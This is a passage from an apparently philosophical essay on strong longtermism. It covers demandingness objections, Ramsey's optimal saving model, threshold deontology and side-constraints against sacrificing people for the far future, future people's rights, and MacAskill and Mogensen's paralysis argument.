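Helping the far future may also require great sacrifice from the helper. The complaint that a moral theory asks too much of people is called the demandingness objection, and until recently philosophers discussed it mainly in connection with poverty. In 1972, when people were dying of hunger and disease in East Bengal, Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they did. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to pull the child out, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer saw no moral difference between this child and one starving thousands of miles away, so you ought to give the price of the clothes to famine relief as well. After you give it, another child still needs help. In the stronger of the two versions of Singer's argument, you must keep giving until giving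 more would cause you as much suffering as it would relieve.

Critics reply that morality cannot require this, though most of them accept that it is sometimes very demanding. For instance, you may not run somebody over to reach hospital in time, even if you will die otherwise. According to *Care and demandingness*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, the strongest resistance is to a demand that never stops, under which you may sleep or see your friends only because it makes you a better helper.

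The same essay points out that having to give up a lot for something is a poor reason to doubt its value. If an expensive treatment would save your legs, its price is no evidence that losing them would be less bad. Similarly, the sacrifice needed to protect the far future is no evidence against axiological strong longtermism, which is only a claim about value. Greaves and Tarsney agree that anyone who finds the implications too demanding should give up the duty to maximise value and keep their view of what is valuable. A strict consequentialist can't do this, because strict consequentialism includes the duty to maximise value.

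### A hundred million to one

In his talk *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen (2019) argues that if the far future holds most of the value at stake, utilitarianism requires rich and poor alike to serve the far future, rather than requiring the rich to help the poor, as philosophers have mistakenly assumed. He also argues that several standard ways of limiting or excusing utilitarianism's demands then fail. His paper *Moral demands and the far future* addresses the same theme.

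The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's version of a prerogative lets you multiply your own welfare by some number greater than one before comparing it with everyone else's. Mogensen takes an estimate from Bostrom that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives. To be excused from dying for a slightly larger reduction, you would have to value your own life more than a hundred million times as highly as a stranger's. If we give even 1% credence to space settlement and digital minds, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives.

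Few people will ever have to die for such a cause, but the problem also arises with money. Suppose that losing $10,000 would be a hundredth as bad for you as losing your life. The money would save 2.5 lives if spent on bed nets, so you would have to weight your own welfare 250 times as heavily as a stranger's to be allowed to keep it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, with only 10^14 future lives at stake, the same gift would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and the weight you need rises to a million. With 10^24 lives at stake, it rises to 10^16. A prerogative to weight your own welfare 250 times as heavily as a stranger's seems very generous, but it would not allow you to keep the money in either of these cases.

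### An economy that saves 97.5%

Economists have known of a similar problem since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. In a simple version of his model, every generation is the same size, everyone within a generation is equally well off, and capital earns a constant return, r. Output is r times the capital stock. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, which makes later generations richer.

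Two more numbers depend on ethical judgements. The discount on future welfare, d, is the rate at which a person's welfare counts for less with each year of delay. The aversion to inequality, e, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra pound does twice as much good for someone who consumes half as much if e is 1, and four times as much if e is 2.

Investing a pound for a year earns r. But the people who receive the proceeds have their welfare discounted by d, and they are richer by the growth rate g, which lowers the value of each pound to them by e times g. A generation should save until the return only just makes up for these losses, so that r = d + eg. If it saves a share s of its output, capital and consumption both grow at the rate sr. Putting sr in place of g and rearranging gives the best saving rate:

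s = (1 − d/r)/e

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, used this result to criticise the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that set d at 0.1% a year and e at 1. With a 4% return, those figures imply that the present generation should save 97.5% of its output, a rate Dasgupta called "patently absurd". Britain was then saving about 15%. If two countries started with the same capital and one saved 97.5% while the other saved 15%, people in the first would consume less for about 107 years.

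The economist Brad DeLong, quoted by Econlib, objected that the comparison with Britain's 15% is misleading because output in this model counts every increase in wealth, unlike the GDP that governments report. But living on a fortieth of one's income would be a severe sacrifice however broadly income is measured.

The saving problem is important because it does not depend on tiny probabilities or enormous populations. In Mogensen's version, d is only the annual chance that humanity dies out, so nobody's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the value of the future reduces the required saving only slightly. A 20% risk of extinction per century is about 0.22% a year, and with e at 1 the best saving rate is still 94%.

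The model's weak point is its assumption that investment earns the same return forever and that people keep benefiting from growth. Greaves and Tarsney doubt this. Beyond a certain income, more money seems to make little difference to how well people live, and the Earth can support only a limited number of people. Faster growth may therefore only bring us to these limits sooner, in which case the present generation should save much less.

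One can also reduce the demand by changing the ethical numbers. This table shows the best saving rate at a 4% return.

| Discount on future welfare (d) | Aversion to inequality (e) | Best saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 3.4% | 1 | 15% |

Raising d, the annual rate at which future welfare is discounted, to 3.4% makes the model's saving rate match Britain's, but a person's welfare a century from now then counts for only about a thirtieth as much as ours. The choice of d also has a large effect on estimates of climate damage. The economist William Nordhaus, who started d at 3%, estimated the damage from an extra ton of carbon at $13, while the Stern Review's central figure was $310. When Nordhaus used Stern's d in his own model, his estimate rose to about $150.

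A high discount rate, d, is hard to justify on principle. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, you have no less reason to buy a present, even though the birthday is now a thousand years away. The mere passage of time therefore seems not to matter. Choosing a high d because a low one would demand too much of us is like deciding that a restaurant's food is worse because the restaurant is far away.

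Dasgupta accepts Stern's low d and thinks the mistake lies in e. He argues that we have little direct sense of what e should be, so we should be wary of a value with absurd results. This is a reasonable way to learn about e only if our reaction to the 97.5% is a judgement about which outcome is better, not about how much anyone may ask of us.

Mogensen reports that Dasgupta has suggested values of e between 2 and 4. A higher e gives less weight to benefits for the rich. This lowers the saving rate, because later generations will be richer than we are, but it also gives less weight to what today's rich lose by giving to the poor. Suppose one person lives on £50,000 a year and another on £500, and that most of any transfer between them is lost. If e is 1, it is worth taking up to £495 from the richer person so that £5 reaches the poorer one. If e is 2, it is worth taking almost £25,000, and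 if e is 3, about £46,000. The rich would then have to keep giving even when their gifts did almost no good. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper concludes that this demands even more than the older, poverty-centred utilitarianism seemed to.

### Demands without an emergency

Utilitarians often attribute their theory's demands to the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford describes the present as a constant emergency, in which the rich could always help people in desperate need. Peter Railton similarly thinks that consequentialism would disrupt our lives far less if wealth were more equal and governments less repressive. On this view, a moral theory can reasonably be very demanding in terrible circumstances, as most are in wartime, provided it leaves people largely free in normal ones.

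Mogensen replies that Ramsey's model contains no emergency. Everyone in a generation has the same wealth, nobody is oppressed, and the economy grows steadily. The demand to save arises because capital is productive, which is ordinarily a good thing, and every later generation faces the same demand. It is hard to see what would count as favourable conditions if these do not. No real society has an economy like this, but Ashford and Railton were also describing an imagined world, in which justice had made morality easy.

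Another excuse appeals to fairness. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that you should not have to do more because other people do less than they should. In his view, you have a duty to sacrifice only as much as you would have to if everyone did their part from now on. This greatly reduces what you must give to fight poverty, because if all rich people gave, each would need to give only a little.

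Later generations must also do their part for the far future. If the next generation will consume everything it inherits, then with e at 1 and d close to zero, the present generation would do best to consume about half its capital and leave the rest. It should save 97.5% of its output only if it can trust all later generations to save too. Under Murphy's principle, we should assume that it can, which makes the demand heavier. Similarly, protecting humanity from extinction achieves more if our descendants will be careful too.

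One might argue instead that our ancestors' failures limit what we owe. If they had saved as much as utilitarianism required, we would be far richer, so perhaps we cannot be required to live below the standard we would then have had. Mogensen answers that Murphy's principle is only forward-looking. It prevents your duty from becoming mine while you can still carry it out, but the dead can no longer carry out theirs.

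### The cost of going without help

A moral theory can also burden people by permitting others not to help them. Murphy and David Sobel draw attention to these passive burdens, which discussions of demandingness tend to ignore. A morality that lets the rich keep their luxuries places a heavy burden on poor people who die for lack of medicine. Sobel therefore suspects that the demandingness objection assumes what it needs to prove, namely that our claim to keep our resources is stronger than other people's claim to receive them.

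This reply is strong when the money would go to the poor. Mogensen argues that it fails when the money would go to the far future. Because of the non-identity problem, we do not burden future people by doing nothing for them, as long as their lives are worth living. Meanwhile, the present poor lose the help they could have had. A utilitarian who serves the far future therefore imposes heavy costs on the giver and on the poor, and cannot show that the sacrifice spares anyone else equally large costs.

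This conclusion is too strong for threats to people already alive, because each of them has an ordinary complaint against a policy of doing nothing. But bed nets would save more people alive today for the same money, so these complaints do not justify neglecting the poor.

Future people whose lives are worse than nothing are a more important exception. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which causes great suffering and kills young children, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. Mogensen calculates that at this rate a future of 10^16 people would include tens of billions of children with the disease. A child who exists only to suffer has a complaint against those who could have prevented it. Sobel's argument therefore still has force for longtermists who aim to reduce future suffering. It also counts against simply increasing the number of future people, since, as Southan notes,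 a larger population will probably include more miserable lives.

### Drawing a limit

Large enough numbers overwhelm any multiplier in Scheffler's prerogative, so one might prefer an absolute cap. Once you had given a certain share of your lifetime income, perhaps a tenth, morality could require nothing more, however many lives were at stake. Greaves and MacAskill do not argue for a cap, but they say that even if there is one, society and the vast majority of people in rich countries are nowhere near it.

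It is hard to dispute that society as a whole could spend much more on protecting the far future without great sacrifice. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its output, on reducing existential risk. Raising that a hundredfold would cost each of us about 0.1% of our income. But this only postpones the demandingness objection. If there is no cap on what morality can demand, we may still have the same duty to give after spending far more. If there is a cap, we need to know where it lies and why.

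A cap on required giving also protects only the giver. If you must give a tenth of your income and the stakes principle determines where it goes, the whole tenth goes to the far future and none to the poor. The cap therefore does not address objections to longtermism made on behalf of the poor.

Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. This limits what morality can demand, but it departs from consequentialism as defined here, which requires the best act. They must also say how much good is enough. If the standard is an absolute amount, such as ten lives saved, then on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted figures you could meet it by giving $10 to AI safety and do nothing else for anyone. If the standard is a share of the best you could do, say a tenth, you would have to give AI safety about a tenth of what you could give. That seems moderate,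 but you could not meet the same standard by spending everything you own on bed nets, because on those figures they do only one four-thousandth as much good per dollar.

Scalar consequentialists avoid the question by dropping the idea of duty. They hold that acts are only better or worse, not right or wrong, so their theory demands nothing. *Care and demandingness* suggests that utilitarians may already be close to this view. Many of them say that we must give away nearly everything, but they would not blame or punish those who don't the way they would someone who let a child drown in a pond. This makes it doubtful that they mean "must" in the ordinary sense.

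Scalar consequentialism does away with duty, but this may bring little relief to someone who cares about future people, since Chappell's point in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* that good people do not stop at their duty still applies. Scalar consequentialists rank a comfortable life very far below one spent reducing existential risk, and they cannot call the comfortable life permissible, because without duty there is no permission either. They do spare people an accusation of wrongdoing, which matters because guilt can lead people to make extreme sacrifices that they have not thought through. *Care and demandingness* warns against such sacrifices because people burn out, and because we should be especially unsure of our reasoning when it leads us to something unusual, demanding and irreversible.

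### From the next dollar to the whole economy

The longtermist calculations described so far mostly concern how to spend the next dollar. Greaves and Tarsney ask whether they also apply to most other dollars and decisions. Minimal longtermism holds that it is extremely important for philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers to direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. This could be true even if spending 2% of world output would use up the best opportunities. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects mainly determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world output already went to improving the far future.

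How much we should spend on reducing existential risk depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this by assuming that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so the value of an extra dollar halves every time spending doubles. Suppose an extra dollar spent on existential risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people who live on $500 a year. The two would do equal good after spending on risk rose tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01% of world output. Giving everyone on Earth $500 a year would take 4% of world output, which is 400 times as much. The best division of the whole economy keeps this 400-to-1 ratio, so about 0.25% goes to reducing risk and the rest to consumption.

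If the extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the same reasoning implies spending 71% of world output on reducing risk, which leaves everyone about $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists think the true ratio is ten or less, and others 10,000 or more. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets. With that ratio, world output would be split equally between reducing risk and consumption, and the share for reducing risk should be even higher if bed nets do more good than cash. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would leave almost nothing to consume. Minimal longtermists must therefore believe either that returns diminish much faster than this or that the true ratio is much lower. Nobody has shown that minimal longtermism is right, but it may be, since Greaves and Tarsney admit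 that the case for their assumption about returns is far from conclusive.

The answer also affects how much Murphy's principle demands. If the best total is 0.25% of world output, your fair share among people now living is around 0.25% of your income, and once you give that, you have done your part even if others give nothing. If the best total is 71%, even a fair share is extremely demanding for everyone.

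Spending a large share of output on the far future need not make life miserable. Greaves and Tarsney describe a possible world where most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or preventing bioterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have little healthcare and no entertainment. In another, targeted work soon reaches its limits, and the best way to protect the future is to have good government, a healthy economy and a free, happy and well-educated population. They find the bleak world somewhat less plausible because people would burn out or rebel. But that reason depends on human psychology, and a consequentialist would have to welcome the bleak world if people could be trained to endure it. Greaves and Tarsney think that if the bleak world really would be best, we should probably move significantly towards it.

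The number of decisions affected also matters, because the strongest objection is to a demand that never stops. Many decisions, such as how a transport minister spends the bus budget or what you eat for breakfast, include no option like funding AI research or negotiating an arms treaty. But an expensive breakfast leaves you less to save, which slightly slows economic growth, and a nutritious one may help you work better. If the far future is valuable enough, even these faint effects could outweigh the pleasure of the meal. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, partly because nobody knows how faint the effects are or whether faster growth is good for the far future. If the expansive view is correct, a maximiser has to consider the far future even in everyday choices, whereas on the minimal view it matters greatly when you choose a career but has little bearing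 on most decisions after that.

### Integrity and alienation

Some critics would object to devoting one's life to the far future even if this required little sacrifice of comfort or money. Their objection goes back to Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that utilitarianism undermines a person's integrity. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks is wrong. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and make faster progress. A utilitarian must apparently tell George to accept. Williams thought it absurd to expect people to abandon the commitments on which they have built their lives whenever the sum of everyone's interests favours doing so. If the interests of future people make up most of that sum, the conflict is likely to arise for almost anyone with other commitments, such as a nurse who could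 give more money to AI safety by becoming a banker.

Ashford replied to Williams that integrity would be safe if the world were not in a state of emergency, but Ramsey's model makes this doubtful. *Care and demandingness* suggests a better reply. A parent who gives up a career to nurse a sick child may regret the loss but need not feel at odds with himself, because he cares about the child more than the career. Someone who cares about future people in the same way could serve them wholeheartedly. But this reply works only for people who have such a commitment, and Williams's point was that morality should not override the commitments people actually have. It seems more promising to deny that integrity always takes priority. George's convictions deserve respect, but few of us would excuse a surgeon who let a patient die to finish a novel.

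Riedener argues that longtermists cannot easily have such a wholehearted commitment. People in a million years may enjoy art made with magnetic fields or merge their minds with their friends'. We cannot appreciate the value of such things, and we don't know which of them will exist, so we can want future lives to go well only in the abstract. Riedener compares this to praising a soup that you cannot taste. He thinks that acting for the sake of something whose value you don't appreciate is inauthentic, and that this gives you some reason not to do it.

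He also thinks that helping the far future adds less meaning to our lives. In his example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who lives very well. Even if Egan could have foreseen this, Imani's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to his, because Djamila's character and care shaped it. Someone who funds AI safety is at best in Egan's position, since countless other causes will determine what any life is like in a million years.

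Riedener agrees that even if we counted future people a hundred thousand times less, their numbers would still outweigh these considerations, as they outweigh Scheffler's prerogative. He proposes instead that in some contexts the concerns of the present take priority however many future people are involved, because a person who always followed longtermist reasoning would be alienated from everything they could really value. He does not think the present takes priority in every choice, and he accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

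Riedener's argument assumes that our lives go well partly because they contain a variety of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that the goods of the far future will be radically unfamiliar. But if pleasure and pain are what matter, we already understand both. Even if he is right about the goods, we can understand the evils. We know why it is bad for a child to die of Tay-Sachs disease, and it would be just as bad in a million years. Wanting to prevent such suffering seems as authentic as wanting to prevent malaria. Riedener could still say that our part in preventing it would be too indirect to give our lives much meaning, but that seems a weak reason to let it happen.

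A longtermist can also reply that few people need to live in the way Riedener describes. If minimal longtermism is correct, someone could spend part of a career or income on existential risk and otherwise live among familiar things. Riedener anticipates a reply like this and answers that longtermists would still have to regard their ordinary concerns as almost absurdly trivial. This is true of someone who believes the expansive view, but a minimal longtermist can think that most everyday choices have no predictable effect on the far future.

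Unlike a cap on sacrifice, Riedener's view gives us a reason to help people now living. He thinks the United States should invest more in AI safety but also help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' own sake, even when this does less expected good. Yet his explanation of why they take priority over future people depends on what we can appreciate and what gives our lives meaning, and a refugee might reasonably want a better reason.

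## Whether enough future value can override people's rights

If someone refuses to give up their money or their life for the far future, another person might still take both for its sake. Most of us think rights protect us against this, just as they protect a healthy patient from a surgeon who wants to use their organs to save five others. But the far future holds much more value than five lives, and the third step in the charge of implication is that nobody's rights can outweigh that much value.

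### Three views of side-constraints

Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, recognise no side-constraints. If killing one patient to save five would have the best consequences, the surgeon ought to do it. Some consequentialists try to avoid this conclusion by saying that we have a duty not to make the world worse through our actions, but no duty to make it better. The surgeon would then have a duty not to kill the one patient and no duty to save the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that it is unclear how a consistent consequentialist could justify a restriction of this kind. Longtermists would also have reason to reject it, because it would remove the duty to improve the future.

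Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Robert Nozick made the term "side-constraint" familiar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a footnote, he leaves open whether we may violate these constraints to avert a moral catastrophe, though readers often take him for an absolutist.

Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that side-constraints give way once enough is at stake. Perhaps you may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a city. Shelly Kagan, a critic of deontology, calls this middle position "moderate deontology". It appeals mainly because it avoids an objection to absolutism, which Cook sets out in a thesis defending the moderate view. An absolutist must let a catastrophe happen whenever the only way to prevent it is to violate a constraint. If the catastrophe is human extinction,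 the person whose rights the absolutist respects will probably die in it too.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander objects that the threshold has no basis in the theory. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports the complaint that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added by deontologists only to escape counterexamples. If the threshold is a thousand lives, a killing that would be murder when 999 people are in danger becomes permissible when one more person wanders into danger. Someone who wanted to do the killing could even make it permissible by pushing that person into danger.

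A threshold deontologist can reply that many real distinctions have no exact boundary. Some people are bald, for example, though no particular number of hairs separates them from everyone else. This seems a fair answer to the question of where the threshold lies. But when the far future is at stake, we seem to be above the threshold wherever we put it.

### A threshold of a million lives

Suppose you may kill one innocent person to save a million, and that expected lives count in the same way as certain ones. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, there are 10^14 lives to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million then saves

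10^14 × 10^−8 = 10^6 lives

in expectation, which is exactly the threshold. On their figures for AI safety, $1 million of careful spending achieves a reduction of that size. A man who could inherit $1 million by murdering his aunt, and who would give it all to AI safety, would therefore be permitted to kill her, if the murder had no other effects on the future. On the main estimate of 10^24 lives, the necessary reduction is one in 10^18, and a hundredth of a cent would buy it.

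Raising the threshold doesn't help much. If you may kill only to save a billion people, the nephew needs $1 billion on the restricted estimate, but still only ten cents on the main one.

The threshold might also rise with the number of victims. If killing one person requires saving a million lives, killing the 83 million people of Germany requires saving 8.3 × 10^13. On the restricted estimate, the bombing would have to lower the risk of extinction by 83 percentage points, but Häggström's lunatic poses a risk of only one in a million. A threshold deontologist who accepts that estimate can therefore oppose the bombing. On the main estimate, however, a reduction of one in 12 billion would meet the threshold, and the risk the lunatic poses is much larger than that.

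On cautious estimates, threshold deontologists have more trouble ruling out single murders than genocide. The threshold was also meant to allow for rare emergencies, but if expected future lives count towards it, anyone with a little money and a plan for the far future would count as facing an emergency every day.

### What should count towards the threshold

A threshold deontologist might refuse to count a rescue unless it is reasonably likely. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable outcomes has serious drawbacks. Doing so makes what we ought to do depend on how we describe the world. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a thousand. A one-in-500 risk of a pandemic this decade then counts, but if we divide it into ten yearly risks of about one in 5,000, none of them does. Ignoring improbable outcomes also makes us indifferent between a small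 risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one, if both are improbable enough.

These are serious objections to ignoring small chances altogether. But a threshold deontologist could ignore small chances just when deciding whether they justify violating someone's rights, and still consider them when deciding whether to wear a cycle helmet or fund asteroid surveys. Indifference then seems much less strange. If one man wants to kill his aunt for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a city, and another for the same chance of saving the world, it seems right to refuse both. To address the problem of description, we could consider the total chance that the killing saves a great many people, without dividing it into years or causes.

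A minimum probability restrains individuals more than governments, however. A state that seized enough property, or silenced enough people, might have a reasonable chance of changing the far future, even though no single act would. If we judge the whole campaign at once, as seemed right for 100,000 donors who each give $10,000, it could meet the minimum.

Requiring the rescued people to be identifiable would be too strict. We may presumably confine someone with a deadly infectious disease even if we don't know who would otherwise catch it.

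It may be better to deny that saving lives and creating them count equally. Mogensen argued that the happiness of people we might create can justify an act without ever requiring it, which left open whether it could justify violating someone's rights. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) offers a thought experiment that suggests it can't. You have a wand, and each wave creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody else will ever know about. Bramble thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down and get on with your life.

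Suppose the wand works only if you first kill a stranger. Most people who think Bramble is wrong, and that waving the ordinary wand would be very good, will still think you may not kill for it. If so, the millions who count towards the threshold must be people we save rather than people we add. Extinction would then count mainly as the death of the eight billion people now alive. Reducing the risk by one in a hundred million would save only 80 of them in expectation. To save a million, the nephew would need to reduce it by one in 8,000, which would cost about $12.5 billion.

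This restriction is less useful against threats to people who will exist anyway, such as a permanent tyranny, because sparing them misery is not the same as creating them. A threshold deontologist could add conditions, such as that the danger be imminent, that nothing else would avert it, or that the victim be partly responsible for it. Bostrom set conditions of this kind on preemptive force. Each added condition makes the permission to kill depend less on a sum, which weakens Alexander's objection that it depends on one arbitrary number. Opponents of aggregation can reject the sum from the start, because Curran's reasoning implies that no number of claims, each resting on a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, can outweigh the victim's claim not to die.

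### Absolute rights and small risks

Absolutists don't need to decide what counts towards a threshold of lives, but they do need to say how they treat risk, because almost everything we do might kill somebody. If they forbid any act that might violate a right, nobody may drive a car or convict a criminal. If they forbid only acts that are certain to violate one, the prohibition will hardly ever apply.

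The obvious compromise is to permit an act when the chance that it violates someone's rights is low enough. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, observes that such a limit seems arbitrary, and Alexander makes the same complaint about thresholds set in numbers of lives. The limit can also permit a series of acts that together are almost certain to violate someone's rights. Suppose a court may convict if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 1%. If 500 defendants each have a 0.9% chance of being innocent, and the chances are independent, the court may convict all of them, even though it is about 99% certain to punish at least one innocent person.

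An absolutist about rights who permits some risk of killing an innocent person has to set a limit on that risk, and the far future makes the limit harder to choose. If it stays fixed however much is at stake, the absolutist may have to let everyone die rather than take a small risk of killing one person. If the limit rises with the stakes, an absolutist who thinks there could be 10^24 future lives might permit an act that is 99% likely to kill an innocent person, so the right wouldn't offer much protection.

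### The guillotine

In a footnote to their argument about duty, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether it could justify atrocities. The French Revolution, for example, may have had good long-term consequences because it helped bring about a more liberal and democratic world. They ask whether strong longtermism would then justify the guillotine.

They give two reasons why it does not. First, it is much more plausible that a side-constraint this serious is absolute or nearly so. At the very least, they say, high expected value alone does not justify violating it. Second, when violating a serious side-constraint would promote the long-term good, another option will almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without the violation. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

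The first reason is consistent with the rest of their argument, since their stakes principle applies only where no serious side-constraint does. It also shows that they don't accept the simple threshold on which the nephew relied. But they don't say what more it takes to justify violating a serious constraint, and they think *minor* constraints do give way when a great deal is at stake. The constraint against using the guillotine is clearly serious and the one against white lies is clearly minor, but it is harder to classify the one against stealing $1 million from a billionaire who would barely notice. On their restricted figures, that theft could save a million lives in expectation. Their view therefore makes it much less clear whether future value could justify fraud than whether it could justify a massacre.

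A strict consequentialist cannot use the first reason at all, and can use the second only in a stronger form. If a peaceful route does nearly as much good as a violent one, someone who believes in side-constraints has every reason to take it. A consequentialist must still take whichever route does more good, and with the far future at stake, a tiny percentage difference can amount to an enormous number of lives. Suppose that the violent route secures a future worth 10^14 lives, and the peaceful one secures 99.9999% as much. The difference is a hundred million lives, compared with the roughly 17,000 people revolutionary courts executed during the Terror.

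The second reason also assumes that we have to choose between the two routes, but often we could take both. On these figures, a donor who has already given everything to AI safety can do still more good by robbing a neighbour and donating the money too. The consequentialist therefore has to argue that such crimes do more harm than good in the long run, or that keeping to firm rules produces better results.

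Greaves and MacAskill are probably right about France. The revolutionaries had issued the Declaration of the Rights of Man four years before the Terror began, and France did not have a lasting republic until the 1870s. But this was harder to see in 1793, when foreign armies were invading and parts of the country were in revolt. People who commit atrocities for a better future usually believe that gentler methods would fail. The second reason is therefore more useful for judging such acts afterwards than for guiding people at the time, whereas a firm side-constraint would have applied even to revolutionaries who misjudged their alternatives.

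MacAskill accepts side-constraints as a personal view too. In a tweet on 16 August 2022, which Bramble quotes, he rejected the utilitarian idea that the ends always justify the means and endorsed moral side-constraints, which he summed up as "don't violate people's rights!" He posted it about three months before FTX collapsed, so it wasn't a response to the fraud. The tweet counts against critics who assume that a leading longtermist must be prepared to sacrifice anybody, though MacAskill doesn't say in it whether the constraints give way when enough is at stake. Bramble also points out that the constraints wouldn't stop longtermists from leaving people without decent healthcare, education or food.

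### Rights for people who do not exist yet

In the arguments so far, only people now alive have rights, and those rights are weighed against the welfare of future people. The balance might shift if future people have rights too. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that they already do.

Floris imagines that we can spend resources either on limiting climate change, which will badly affect people two thousand years from now, or on trivial benefits for ourselves. If we choose the trivial benefits, we wrong those future people now by ignoring their claims, even if a later generation solves the problem and they never suffer. Floris therefore calls them "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist, and compares them to the dead. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend respects a person who no longer exists, so it seems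 people don't have to exist now to have a claim on us.

But Floris thinks that expected persons have less stringent rights than we do. We care about expected persons only because we care about persons, so being an expected person gets its value from being a person. Floris argues that the source of this value is worth more than what derives from it, just as educating a poor community is worth more than having the opportunity to educate it. Expected persons have this lower status only until they exist, so people in the year 4000 will then have the same status that we have now.

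A less stringent right can override a more stringent one if more is at stake. Protecting future people from disaster takes priority over trivial benefits to us, much as many people who rank humans above animals would still accept a slight pain to spare an animal agony. But if the same resources could feed people who are chronically undernourished now, and food matters as much to them as protection from climate change matters to future people, Floris says we should feed the hungry.

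From this Floris concludes that respecting future people's rights can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key one, which is compatible with moderate longtermism but not with strong longtermism. Ruling out strong longtermism seems too quick, because Floris compares interests of equal weight but does not say how many weaker rights it takes to outweigh a stronger one. If we may add rights up, and each future person's right counts for a thousandth of a present person's, then the rights of 10^14 future people count for as much as those of a hundred billion present people. Floris needs some limit on aggregation to exclude strong longtermism.

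Floris's reason for ranking the rights this way is also open to doubt. Suppose one bomb will kill a person tomorrow and another will certainly kill a person born next century. Floris must say that the second victim has a weaker right against the bomber today. The reason given is that the value of expected persons derives from the value of persons, but this does not obviously show that the second victim's right is weaker, because that victim will be a full person when the bomb goes off.

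Even so, Floris's account gives little support for killing people for the sake of future generations. On that account, one person's right not to be killed now defeats a future person's equally weighty right. The future rights that Floris mentions, such as the rights to a sustainable environment and to sufficient resources, could more plausibly justify a carbon tax than killing. They are not rights to be born, so nobody could use them to show that extinction violates the rights of 10^14 people who would then never exist.

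### Why it might be wrong to drive to the supermarket

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) try to show that side-constraints give us a reason to adopt a morality that serves only the far future, even though such constraints seem like the natural defence against one.

"The Paralysis Argument" begins, as Lenman does, with the way trivial acts change who is born. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay people who will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Many of the people born as a result will drive too. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the centuries, your trip will therefore cause a great many deaths and prevent a great many others.

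Consequentialists can give Greaves's reply to Lenman, that the deaths and the rescues cancel out in expectation. People who believe in side-constraints apparently can't, because they think that causing harm is worse than allowing it and that reasons not to harm outweigh reasons to benefit. They think, for example, that you may not drive over one person on a narrow path to save five others from drowning.

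Suppose that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing or allowing one, and that your trip to buy milk will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. The deaths count for −2,000 and the rescues for +1,000, which leaves a balance of −1,000. If you stay at home, the same number of people will die and the same number will escape death, but you will only have allowed this, so the balance is zero. The benefit of having milk is too small to make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to almost anything else you might do, so you should apparently do as little as possible.

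MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the point with a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for rolling them, but a low roll saves someone's life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who believe in side-constraints would refuse to roll, yet they seem to take the same kind of gamble every time they leave the house.

Since nobody believes that we must sit still until we starve, something in the argument must be wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen reject several suggestions about what it is:

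- *Other people's choices come between your trip and the deaths.* But it is wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator chooses to use them and could have bought them elsewhere.
- *The causal chain is too long and obscure.* But suppose a magician shows you a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and tells you that pressing its button will leave a man in the front row dead. If you press it, you kill him.
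- *We may ignore outcomes that are improbable enough.* But if you were about to press a button with a tiny chance of killing one person, and learned that it had the same chance of killing a million, you ought to think again.
- *Sitting still is also a way of doing harm.* It sometimes is, as when an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate. But MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual.

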